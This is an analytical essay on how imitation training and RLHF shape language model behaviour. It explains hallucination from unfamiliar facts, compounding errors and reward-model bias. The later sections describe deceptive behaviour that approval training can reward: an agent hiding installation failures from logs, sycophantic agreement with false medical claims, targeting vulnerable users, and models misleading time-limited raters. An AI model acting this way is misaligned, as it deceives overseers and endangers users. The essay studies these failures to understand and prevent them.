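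The KL divergence that ordinary fine-tuning minimises is a sum over the answers the doctor might give, so it isn't affected by how the model divides probability among answers the doctor would never give. If the model puts 10% of its probability on such answers, the loss is the same whether that 10% goes to a clumsy but correct warning or a dangerous dose. Which one a patient gets depends on how the network happens to generalise.

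Li and Liu describe fine-tuning as a reweighting of what the base model already does. In their account, training raises or lowers the probability of an answer y to a question x according to the ratio

$$\frac{p_{\text{demo}}(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)}$$

where p_demo is the demonstrator's distribution and p₀ the base model's. If the demonstrator gives an answer that the base model has almost no chance of producing, the ratio blows up and the description stops working. They add that demonstrations can carry new information and so extend what a model can do. A language model's limits are therefore less definite than the robot's top speed. It may pick up part of a demonstration and miss the rest.

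### Facts the model doesn't know

Suppose the doctor answers a question about an obscure drug and includes the exact percentage of patients who bleed. A model that saw that figure in pretraining can learn to recall it, but a model that didn't can still learn that answers to such questions contain an exact percentage.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, put this idea in formal terms. A model that can't work out the individual answers to its unfamiliar training questions can still reduce its loss by giving the best single "blind guess" for all of them:

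$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P}\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{unfamiliar}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

Here sᵢ is the demonstrated answer to question i and 𝓛 is the training loss. The guess P is a distribution over answers that does not depend on the question. Kang and colleagues predicted that the model would fall back on the same guess whenever a user asked an unfamiliar question.

They tested this by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. When the correct answers to the unfamiliar training questions were spread evenly over A to D, the model's answers to unfamiliar test questions approached an even spread. When those correct answers were only B or C, the model's answers approached half B and half C. In a trivia task, they relabelled the unfamiliar questions with "I don't know", and the model learned to say this more often as questions became less familiar. When they put the same number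 of these labels on random questions, the model said "I don't know" whether or not it knew the answer.

These were short answers to quiz questions. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler et al., 2026) looked for the same effect in ordinary training data, using 3,468 crowd-written exchanges. A separate model split each answer into claims and wrote five questions about each claim that required knowledge. The base model, Qwen 3 4B, then answered every question twice. A claim counted as known if at least two of its questions drew a supporting answer and no more than two drew a contradicting one. By this standard, about a fifth of the claims were unknown to the model.

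They then trained three versions of the model on the same prompts, each with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. The versions differed only in the mixture of known and unknown claims in the answers. After training, each model wrote biographies of 500 people, and an automatic checker compared the claims with Wikipedia.

| Known claims in the training answers | Biography claims that Wikipedia supported | Biographies refused |
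|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51.8% | 214 of 500 |
| 50% | 39.5% | 13 of 500 |
| 0% | 39.1% | 4 of 500 |

All three models had seen the same number of refusals, but only the one whose demonstrations stayed within its knowledge refused often, while the other two had learned to write the biography anyway. The model that refused is a little like the robot that falls back on the person's failures, except that here failing to answer is usually right.

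Part of the improvement in accuracy comes from refusals, since the percentages cover only the biographies the model wrote. The cautious model also produced fewer supported claims in total, 2,679 against 4,268 for the model trained on the even mixture. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because answers in the three training sets contained different numbers of claims. Still, it is good evidence that demonstrations containing facts a model hasn't learned train it to make claims about things it hasn't learned.

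Later training can undo some of this. Becker and colleagues also tested the public checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B. Wikipedia supported 30.7% of the model's biography claims after fine-tuning on demonstrations, 45.7% after training on preferences, and 51.8% after reinforcement learning with automatic checks. Refusals rose from 9 to 229 over the same stages.

### Facts the model used to know

Unfamiliar demonstrations can also damage knowledge the model already had. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on questions about people, places and works. They called a fact unknown if the model never produced the right answer in many attempts with different prompts. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and stopping training early avoided most of the damage.

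With longer training, the harm was large. A model that trained only on unknown facts answered 95.6% of the best-known test questions correctly at the early stopping point, but only 55.8% once it had memorised its training set. A model that trained only on well-known facts barely changed, going from 98.7% to 98.4%. Across all their runs, a simple linear formula fitted the results well:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

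Here |D| is the size of the training set, and each N is the number of examples of that kind the model had learned so far. Learning an unknown fact lowered accuracy about as much as learning a known one raised it.

The usual explanation was that the model learns to answer whether or not it knows the answer. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, tested that against two alternatives, that new facts use up limited storage or that they interfere with similar facts already stored. They first reproduced the damage in newer models. As Qwen 2.5 1.5B learned 8,000 unknown facts, its accuracy on known facts outside the training set fell by about 15 points from a peak of 93%.

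They then taught the model which countries various invented places were in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random codes. Both kinds of place were equally unknown to the model, and it learned all the facts in both cases. Learning a million new facts lowered its accuracy on real places by 39 points when the names were realistic, but by at most 4 when they were codes. With 10,000 facts, the loss grew steadily with the similarity between the model's internal representations of the invented and real places, from 2.1 points for codes to 10.3 for realistic names.

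Neither a habit of answering nor a lack of storage would produce such a difference, so interference looks like the main cause. This weakens the usual explanation for lost knowledge, but it doesn't contradict Kang and colleagues, who studied questions the model could never answer. A model that fails to learn the doctor's facts may learn to make up similar ones, and a model that succeeds may lose some facts it already knew.

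The damage was smaller with realistic data. On 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of general instructions, ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy on known facts by 7.4 points from its peak. The damage could be worse in medicine, because many drug names resemble one another, but these studies didn't test that.

### Learning from a much stronger reasoner

A demonstration can also use a method that the learner can't carry out. Most of the evidence comes from distillation, in which a small model, the student, imitates solutions written by a stronger one, the teacher. The solutions include the teacher's written reasoning.

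Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, fine-tuned students of different sizes on solutions to 7,500 maths problems. In one comparison, the teachers were two 32-billion-parameter models, one of which wrote long solutions with a lot of self-checking and the other short ones. In another, the teachers had 72 billion and 3 billion parameters. These are the Qwen2.5 students' average scores on five maths tests:

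| Student's parameters | Long reasoning | Short reasoning | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

The smallest students did better with short solutions and the small teacher, while the largest did better with long solutions and the large teacher. A 1.5-billion-parameter student that specialised in maths had less trouble with long reasoning than a general one of the same size, so missing background knowledge may be part of the problem. The words whose ranking changed most after fine-tuning were mainly stylistic, such as "wait", "But" and "Let".

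More demonstrations help, though not always enough. In *Through the Valley*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models on up to 220,000 long solutions by DeepSeek-R1. After 8,000 examples, Gemma 3 1B had lost about three quarters of its original 24% accuracy, and even Qwen2.5 14B had slipped from 50% to 45%. Qwen reached 66% with 32,000 examples, but Gemma was still at 15% after all 220,000.

Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, repeated Li and colleagues' experiments and also tested the students before training. Most of the students got worse after training, whichever teacher they had. The scores in the table therefore mostly show how much worse the students got, and we can't use them to choose a teacher for cases where imitation works.

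Kajitsuka and colleagues then chose reasoning tasks on which the teachers were far ahead of the students, and let each student learn from everything its teacher got right. Most students now improved. Signs that small students learn better from weaker teachers still appeared in 8 of 11 cases where the teachers differed in size, but in only 2 of 10 where they differed in length of reasoning. When one teacher was much better at the task, its students did at least as well as the other teacher's. Most of these results come from single runs with small test sets, so the counts are rough.

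Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) report in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* that a stronger teacher doesn't reliably produce a better or worse student. They paired 11 teachers with 5 students and averaged the scores on four maths tests. A 3-billion-parameter student reached 29.6 with DeepSeek-R1, which scored 91.1, and 34.2 with Qwen-3-8B, which scored only 82.5. It did worst, at 18.2, with Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, one of the weakest teachers at 72.7.

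A measure based on the student's own token predictions did predict success. Yang and colleagues took the average rank of a solution's tokens among the student's predictions and divided it by their average surprisal, the negative logarithm of a token's probability. A lower ratio is better. It means that the student was unlikely to write the solution itself, but that each token was still among its leading candidates. Across teachers, the ratio's correlation with the student's later performance averaged 0.86 in absolute value. This suggests that a developer should worry less about how much better the doctor is than the model, and more about whether the doctor works in a way that is close to what the model might have done.

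### Small errors over a long task

Even a learner that copies single steps well can fail at a long task. A small error may take it into a situation that the demonstrations don't cover, where it makes larger errors and moves further from what it has seen. For example, suppose a chatbot trained on doctors' transcripts wrongly concludes from a patient's message that she has stopped taking warfarin. It will conduct the rest of the consultation on that basis, and none of the transcripts show how to continue after that mistake.

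*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a simple way to estimate the cost. Suppose a task has H steps, the learner errs with probability ε at each step, and after its first error it is lost for good. The chance that the first error comes at step t is ε(1−ε)^(t−1), and the learner then loses the remaining H−t+1 steps. The expected loss is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}(H-t+1)\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon H(H+1)}{2}$$

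With one error per 1,000 steps and a task of 100 steps, the learner loses 4.9 steps on average. If each error spoiled only its own step, the loss would be 0.1 steps. Doubling the task to 200 steps nearly quadruples the average loss, to 18.8 steps.

The classical bound also grows quadratically with the length of the task. If a task has H steps, each worth up to one point, a learner with error rate ε in the situations the expert encounters can fall short of the expert's total by an amount proportional to εH². *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) proves a similar result for tasks with no fixed end and gives an example in which the quadratic growth is unavoidable.

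One response is to let the learner act during training and ask the expert what they would have done in each situation it reaches. For the chatbot, the doctor would correct transcripts of its own consultations. DAgger, the best-known algorithm of this kind, replaces one factor of H with μ, the largest drop in performance that a single wrong action can cause if the expert takes over afterwards. This helps a lot if mistakes are easy to recover from. It doesn't help in the worst case, and *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that no algorithm can avoid quadratic growth without further assumptions, even by consulting the expert.

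Later theory found that the right assumptions aren't very exotic. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied plain imitation with the logarithmic objective that language models already use. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, they compared the learner's shortfall after n demonstrations with the classical result. Leaving out constants, the two are

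$$\text{classical: } \frac{H^2\log|\Pi|}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{logarithmic objective: } \frac{H\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

where |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from. The improvement requires the learner to use one set of parameters at every step, as a language model does. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, a learner's shortfall as a share of the total reward didn't grow with the length of the task. If the expert's choices are partly random, quadratic growth can return in the worst case, though not when mistakes are easy enough to recover from.

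These bounds depend on realisability, which means that the learner can represent the expert's policy. The robot doesn't meet this condition because no setting of its controls produces a fast stack. Foster and colleagues extend their main results to learners that can't represent the expert's policy, but they don't study that case thoroughly. Their work is therefore much less reassuring about a learner that can't copy the doctor than about one that could with enough data.

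Luo and colleagues tested whether errors compound in written reasoning by giving their models arithmetic problems of 5 to 15 operations. After a 7-billion-parameter model was trained on 8,000 long solutions, its accuracy fell by 30% and its average answer grew from about 600 tokens to 3,600. That fits the idea that longer answers leave more room for errors to build up. But the training also changed the model's other habits, so the experiment can't show that length alone caused the drop in accuracy.

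Cutting off a real consultation and asking the model for the next reply measures the model's error rate only in situations that a doctor created. To see whether errors compound, a developer has to let the model conduct the whole consultation.

### The copied picture

Christiano gives another example, in which imitation fails because the discriminator misses a difference. A person draws original pictures, and a model has to imitate them by fooling a discriminator. The model takes an existing picture and changes a few details. It needs only one picture, but to detect the copying, the discriminator would have to compare the result with every picture the model might have used. The model may therefore score as well as an artist would.

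The calculation for the robot assumed a perfect discriminator. A real one can penalise only the differences it detects, and a copied picture may contain nothing that shows it is a copy. Similarly, if a chatbot is supposed to write a fresh assessment of each patient but instead takes another patient's letter and changes the name and age, the result still reads like a doctor's letter because a doctor wrote the original.

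A human rater faces the same difficulty in approval training, but the developer can show the rater how the model made its picture. If the model looked up a particular painting, the rater can look at it too, though this is harder if the model has memorised the painting. The developer can't show a discriminator the same information, because any record of the model's internal workings would reveal which picture was the model's.

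Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't use a discriminator, but its objective gives some protection against copying. A model that could only reproduce old pictures would give almost no probability to new ones, so it would have a very high loss on fresh demonstrations. But a model that copied half the time and drew exactly like the person the other half would give each new picture at least half the probability the person would. Its loss would be at most ln 2, or about 0.7 nats, higher per picture than if it always drew like the person. The total loss on a page of text is typically hundreds of nats, so a developer could easily overlook an increase that small.

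### Which failures look convincing

The robot's collapsing pile is easy to notice, but the chatbot's failure is less obvious. It tells patients to ask their pharmacist whenever a question is hard, because the doctor it imitates sometimes did. Each reply is believable on its own, but an overseer who reads fifty of them will see that something is wrong.

Invented facts are much harder to spot. The model that Becker and colleagues trained on the original, unfiltered demonstrations refused only 4 of the 500 biographies, and Wikipedia supported 36% of the claims in those it wrote. On a broader range of subjects, Google results supported 77% of its claims. An overseer may find these broader answers more misleading, since most of the claims they check will be right. Lost knowledge can also mislead an overseer who remembers the model answering the same question correctly before fine-tuning. Running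 the old questions again would reveal the loss.

Copied reasoning can look careful even when it is wrong. In Luo and colleagues' experiments with Qwen models, the share of solutions containing self-checking rose from below 5% to about 75% after training on 8,000 examples, while accuracy fell. One small model kept writing "wait" and restating its equations, then repeated similar arithmetic mistakes. An overseer with an answer key would catch this, but one who judges solutions by how much checking they appear to contain would probably rate the model's work higher than before training.

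Whether an overseer notices compounding errors depends on how much of the conversation they read. In a medical consultation, the AI's first few replies may be excellent, and the later ones may follow sensibly from a mistake in the middle. To find the mistake, the doctor overseeing the AI has to compare its final advice with what the patient originally said.

A copied letter may contain no medical errors but describe a different patient. The doctor could catch this only by reading the patient's record as well as the letter and noticing a detail that doesn't match.

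## How approval training comes to reward persuasion

In approval training, the model learns from the overseer's verdicts, so each convincing error the overseer accepts makes similar errors more likely. An imitator learns from demonstrations instead, so its training isn't affected when an overseer misses an invented fact in its answer.

### What the overseer has to know

For approval to be sound, Christiano requires the overseer to be better informed than the model about what is good. Arbital's *Informed oversight* states this condition more formally. U(y) is how good an output y really is, and B(y) is the overseer's rating of it. The rating must be an efficient estimate of U(y) relative to the model, which roughly means the model can't predict which way the rating will be wrong. From the model's point of view, aiming for a high rating is then the same as aiming for a good output.

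An overseer can be smarter than the model and still fail this condition, because the model has information about how it made the output that the overseer lacks. Suppose a chatbot fills in a citation by guessing a likely author and year. The computation behind the citation contains evidence that it is a guess, but the doctor rating it sees an ordinary reference. Christiano hoped that an overseer who understood how the model reached an output could detect any such trick. Training the model to explain itself as well could provide that understanding, but an honest explanation sometimes lowers the rating, so the goals of explaining honestly and earning approval conflict.

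OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which Christiano co-wrote, describes an early case. People compared pairs of short video clips, and a reward model learned from their choices. A simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object. Instead, it moved between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp it. The raters were much smarter than the robot, but they couldn't judge depth from the video. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as depth cues.

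Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study overseers who see only part of what happened, such as a log file. The overseer forms beliefs about the rest and uses them to judge which record is better. With unlimited comparisons, ordinary approval training favours the policy that looks best to the overseer. Lang and colleagues prove that if this policy isn't really the best, it has at least one of two faults. The first, deceptive inflation, is leading the overseer to overestimate its results more than the best policy would. The second, overjustification, is sacrificing real quality so that the overseer underestimates its results less. A chatbot that buries the warning about warfarin under references meant to reassure the doctor would be overjustifying.

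In one of their examples, an agent installs software and can suppress the error messages. Some invented numbers show how this can pay. Let a successful installation be worth 1, a failure that appears in the log −1, and a hidden failure −3, because nobody knows to repair it. If half of all installations fail, honest logging is worth 0 on average and hiding errors is worth −1. But when the log is silent, the overseer can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried to install the software, which would be worth 0. If the overseer gives probability q to a hidden failure, hiding errors appears to be worth

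$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-3q) = 0.5 - 1.5q$$

This is more than honest logging earns whenever q is below one third, so the overseer has to be quite suspicious of a silent log for honesty to earn more. An overseer who knew the agent's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly about it would discount a silent log by the right amount, but no real overseer knows that much.

### How training reweights the base policy

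In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out how a biased reward changes a model's behaviour. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual form of approval training. They study cases where the model agrees with a false belief conveyed in the user's message, but their theorems about training apply to any behaviour.

With the usual penalty on drift from the base policy, the policy π for each prompt x should maximise

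$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

where r is the reward and β is the optimisation pressure. In Damani and colleagues' version, β was the weight on the penalty. Here a larger β pushes the model further from where it started, and a penalty weight of 0.1 corresponds to β = 10.

The policy that maximises this is

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z}$$

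where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies each output's probability by a weight that grows exponentially with its reward. If two outputs have the same reward, their probabilities stay in the same ratio. An output that the base policy never produces stays at zero.

Let g be 1 when an output shows some behaviour, such as agreeing with a false claim, and 0 when it doesn't. Shapira and colleagues' first theorem gives the change in how often the model shows it:

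$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^{*}}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\!\left(g,\, e^{\beta r}\right)}{Z}$$

The behaviour becomes more common exactly when it has a positive covariance with the weight, that is, when outputs that show it have a higher average weight than outputs that don't. Under weak pressure the weight is close to 1 + βr, and the change is approximately

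$$\beta\,p(1-p)\,\Delta$$

where p is how often the base policy shows the behaviour. Δ is the gap in mean reward between outputs that show it and outputs that don't. For a single prompt, the sign of Δ then decides the direction.

Suppose a user tells the chatbot that ibuprofen is safe to take with warfarin and asks it to confirm. The base policy agrees 20% of the time, and every agreeing answer earns 0.5 more reward than every correction. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.5β). At β = 4, this factor is 7.4, which raises the odds from 1:4 to 1.85:1 and the probability of agreement from 20% to 65%.

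| Agreement before training | Reward for agreeing | β = 1 | β = 4 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5 higher | 29% | 65% | 97% |
| 20% | 0.5 lower | 13% | 3% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 0.5 higher | 2% | 7% | 60% |

Approval training reinforces whatever behaviour scores higher. It makes a model sycophantic when agreement scores higher than correction, and more accurate when correction scores higher.

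Shapira and colleagues note that there is almost no amplification when the base policy is already confident, because p(1−p) is then close to zero. That is right for weak pressure, but the bottom row of the table shows that it offers limited protection. A model that agreed only 1% of the time still ends up agreeing more often than not at β = 10. (The paper also derives an agreement penalty that would stop the increase.)

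### How biased comparisons create the gap

The reward model learns from comparisons, usually through the Bradley-Terry model, which turns a difference in reward into the probability that a rater prefers one answer to another:

$$P(y \text{ beats } y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(y'))}}$$

Under this formula, a gap of 0.5 means raters choose the agreeing answer 62% of the time. That bias is fairly mild, but at β = 10 it raises the chatbot's agreement rate from 20% to 97%.

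A rater's choice can favour agreement over correction only when one answer in the pair agrees with the user and the other corrects them. For each such pair, Shapira and colleagues take the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, then average over the pairs. If the raters' preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model and the developer has unlimited data, this average equals Δ. When the average is large compared with the error, it still predicts the sign of Δ even if the preferences fit the model only roughly.

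Raters may favour answers that agree with the user because agreement seems kinder, or because they share the user's misconception. If shared misconceptions are common, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, though Shapira and colleagues offer this only as a conjecture. A developer can't remove the bias just by collecting prompts from both sides of a debate, because a rater might prefer the agreeing answer both for a user who trusts a drug and for one who fears it.

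Evidence on real raters is mixed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three public datasets of human comparisons, using a language model to grade how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid.

| Dataset | Preferred answer agreed more | Agreed equally | Agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowd workers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
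| Chatbot Arena (users of a public site) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Much of this preference was appropriate, because the user was often right. But when users made false claims about moral or interpersonal matters, preferred answers in Chatbot Arena were more agreeable 23.4 percentage points more often than they were less agreeable. The difference was only 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where raters slightly favoured pushback. The large difference in Chatbot Arena fits the conjecture about people who rate answers to their own prompts, but the datasets differ in many other ways.

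Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the results weaken the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter because people generally prefer agreement. That seems fair, but even a weak preference can have a large effect after training. If raters chose agreement with a false claim 59% of the time, the reward gap would be about 0.36, and a model that initially agreed 20% of the time would agree about 90% of the time after training at β = 10. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point out that rewarding agreement with valid claims may teach a model to associate agreement in general with reward.

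### Rare answers with very high scores

The gap in mean scores determines the direction of the trend only when pressure is weak. Under strong pressure, the exponential weight depends mostly on the highest scores, so a few outputs with exceptionally high scores can reverse the trend.

The chatbot in the earlier example agrees 20% of the time and earns 0.5 for it. Suppose that 1% of its corrections are so clear that they score 3, and the rest score 0. Agreement still has the higher mean score, and at β = 1 its share of responses rises to 26%. But its share falls to 12% at β = 2 and 0.1% at β = 4, because the very clear corrections then make up most of the responses. Shapira and colleagues construct a similar example to show that the direction of the effect on agreement can change as β grows.

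With a persuasive model, the reversal can go the other way. Suppose most of the chatbot's wrong answers score 0.5 less than a correction, but 1% of them are convincing enough to score 3 more. Raters would prefer one of these convincing answers to a correction 95% of the time. Convincing wrong answers make up one in 500 of the base policy's answers, and the mean score gap between wrong answers and corrections is about −0.47, so a developer who measured that gap would expect training to help. At β = 1, wrong answers fall from 20% to 17%. At β = 2 they rise to 52%, and at β = 4 to 99.8%, almost all of them the convincing kind.

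### Convincing errors without intent

This can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone. The model only has to produce convincing errors occasionally, and the overseer has to rate them at least as highly as the alternatives. A persuasive model is likely to produce more of these errors and earn higher scores for them.

The harm from convincing errors also depends on how often the model is right. Suppose the doctor either accepts or rejects each answer. On a hard question, 1% of the chatbot's answers are right, 9% are wrong but convincing, and 90% are obviously wrong. The right answers and the convincing errors earn the same reward, so training keeps them in a ratio of 1 to 9 while it removes the rest. Under very strong pressure, accuracy rises from 1% to 10% and convincing errors rise from 9% to 90%. The doctor's acceptance rate rises from 10% to 100%, so the training looks very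 successful.

On an easy question, where 90% of answers are right and 1% are convincing errors, the same training leaves only about 1% of answers wrong. So if convincing errors score no higher than right answers, they do the most damage on tasks the model can rarely do properly. An unevenly capable model, which argues well but performs some tasks badly, will face many tasks like that.

The formula describes an ideal optimum, but a real training run reinforces only the outputs it samples. An error with a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing would probably never come up. However, training also changes which outputs are likely, so an error that is too rare to sample at first may become common enough later.

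Some evidence suggests that models defer to users even when there is no approval to gain. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave two GPT and two Claude models multiple-choice questions along with a user's incorrect answer. They told each model that its score depended only on accuracy, and that either the user would see its reply or only a private grader would. The user's answer swayed the models about equally in both cases. The same false claim swayed them more when it came from an apparently credible outside source than when it came from the user.

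Some of a base policy's agreement may therefore come from a general tendency to treat what is in the prompt as true. Approval training could amplify that tendency without having created it. But the experiment tested finished models, and a habit that began as approval-seeking might persist when nobody's approval is at stake. So the experiment is better evidence of how these models behave now than of how they came to behave that way.

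### The reward model, the rater and the user

Approval can come from a reward model, a paid rater or an end user. An error that fools one of them may not fool the others.

In most training, the policy learns from the reward model's score, so the reward model is the most direct target. If padded answers score highly, training will produce padding even though nobody has been persuaded of anything.

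A reward model can also lack information that any human judge would want. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a model to answer questions about a story and argue for its answers. According to ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, the reward model saw the question, the possible answers and the argument, but not the story. It badly failed Christiano's condition for an overseer, because it could not check the argument against the story and could reward only how plausible the argument sounded.

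The planted-error test measures how well the paid rater catches errors. A rater has more general knowledge than a small reward model but often has only a few minutes, and Wen and colleagues report that people working under a time limit accepted more wrong answers from a model after its approval training. The developer can give the reward model the same 200 checked answers as the doctor and count how often a wrong answer scores higher than a right one. If the reward model fails where the doctor succeeds, better training data or a better reward model may help. If both fail on the same answers, the developer has to improve the human judgements first.

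End users differ from both because they bring their own beliefs and wishes to the conversation. A user who wants to hear that ibuprofen is safe may give a thumbs up to an answer that a paid doctor would reject. Users may also rate an answer before its consequences appear. Developers like this kind of feedback because it is free and plentiful, but it rewards the model for treating different users differently.

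This can happen because the reweighting formula applies to each prompt separately. Suppose agreement with a false claim scores 0.5 lower than disagreement for 98% of users and 0.5 higher for the other 2%, and the conversation reveals which kind of user is asking. At β = 4, a model that initially agrees 20% of the time ends up agreeing with the first group 3% of the time and the second group 65%. Its overall rate falls to 4.5%, so an average across users would show a large improvement. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports this kind of targeting with simulated users, even when only 2% of them were vulnerable.

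### How often reward models favour agreement

To find out how common a positive gap is, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia added user pressure to factual questions. In some prompts, the user suggested an answer but admitted to being unsure. In others, the user challenged the model's first answer and asked if it was sure. For each of these prompts, the researchers generated 64 answers under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate, then scored all 128 with public reward models.

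Agreeing with the user's mistake had a higher mean score than correcting it on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged the model's first answer, and it was similar for three reward models with between 0.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Training on these scores would therefore tend to reward repeating the user's mistake on about a third of the prompts.

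They also tested whether the gap predicts what happens under pressure, using best-of-N selection, in which the model writes N answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. This needs no further training, and a larger N means more pressure. Selection depends only on how the answers rank, so even a tiny gap can have a large effect. If every agreeing answer scored slightly above every correction, a model that agreed 20% of the time would agree in 97% of cases with N = 16, because the selected answer would be a correction only if all 16 were.

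As predicted, the selected answers became more sycophantic as N grew on prompts where agreement had the higher mean score, and less sycophantic on the other prompts. The researchers had measured the gap on answers from a different model, so the prediction carried over from one model's outputs to another's. They also found that a public model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before. That is weaker support, because the reward used in its training may have differed from the ones they measured.

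The 30 to 40% figure is less certain than the direction of the effect. The two sets of answers came from different instructions, so they may also differ in style, and a reward model that gives higher scores to confident or encouraging prose would appear to reward agreement. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia acknowledge this and did not control for length or tone. They also note that companies often use much larger reward models than the ones they tested. The test may also understate the problem, because an answer that a model writes when told to agree may be less convincing than its own sincere-sounding mistakes.

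## How much sycophancy and misleading behaviour approval training produces

A reward model that prefers some wrong answers will push training towards them, but only an experiment with human raters can show whether the trained model then misleads people more often. In the best-known such experiment, Wen and colleagues compared a model trained only to imitate demonstrations with the same model after approval training, so their results are directly relevant to choosing between the two methods.

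### False acceptance before and after

In the reading task, the model got a question about a story of roughly 5,000 tokens, chose one of two answers and argued for it. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program for a problem that came with about 34 unit tests, which check the program's output on known inputs. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on existing answers and arguments, and DeepSeek-Coder 7B on reference programs. They then trained both models on a stand-in for human approval.

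For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models' answers. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This roughly matches how people checked programs in a pilot study, where evaluators wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average.

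The raters were 35 freelancers and 10 students with Python experience. The freelancers had three minutes per reading question and could consult the story, while the students had ten minutes per program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which version of the model they were judging. The false acceptance rates below cover questions that both versions got wrong.

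| Task and source of reward | False acceptance, imitation only | False acceptance, after approval training | Change in approval of all outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 points |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. After approval training, the raters accepted more than half of the wrong reading answers, which is worse than chance. Laziness doesn't explain this, because they used their full three minutes with both versions, spent slightly longer on the approval-trained model's programs, and wrote slightly more tests for them.

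Both versions of the reading model made up evidence, but raters found the approval-trained version's inventions more convincing. It also argued consistently for its chosen answer, whereas the earlier version sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. Programs became harder to read after approval training, and some passed every test the rater wrote. One rater was certain a program was right after it passed four of their tests, though it passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests.

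Wen and colleagues also trained the same starting models with a reward for correct answers. Correctness improved, and false acceptance rose far less than under the approval rewards. The size of the increase therefore depends on what is rewarded, not on reinforcement learning alone.

### The missing story

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll, writing for ICLR Blogposts, had planned to extend this work but found faults in the reading task. The reward model never saw the story, and the model in training saw very little of it because the code cut each story to about 480 tokens. They asked GPT-4o to check the shortened stories, and it judged that 86 to 88% did not contain enough to answer the questions.

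A model in that position can only guess, so training could improve only its argument. The fine-tuned starting model already chose answer B 88.5% of the time, and in the critics' reruns of the approval training, the model ended up giving the same letter about 98% of the time.

The critics then corrected the setup for the Chatbot Arena reward model. They gave the full story to both models, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during approval training, whereas it had stayed around 50% in the original. The reward rose too, so there was no sign of reward hacking, which the critics define as reward rising while correctness falls.

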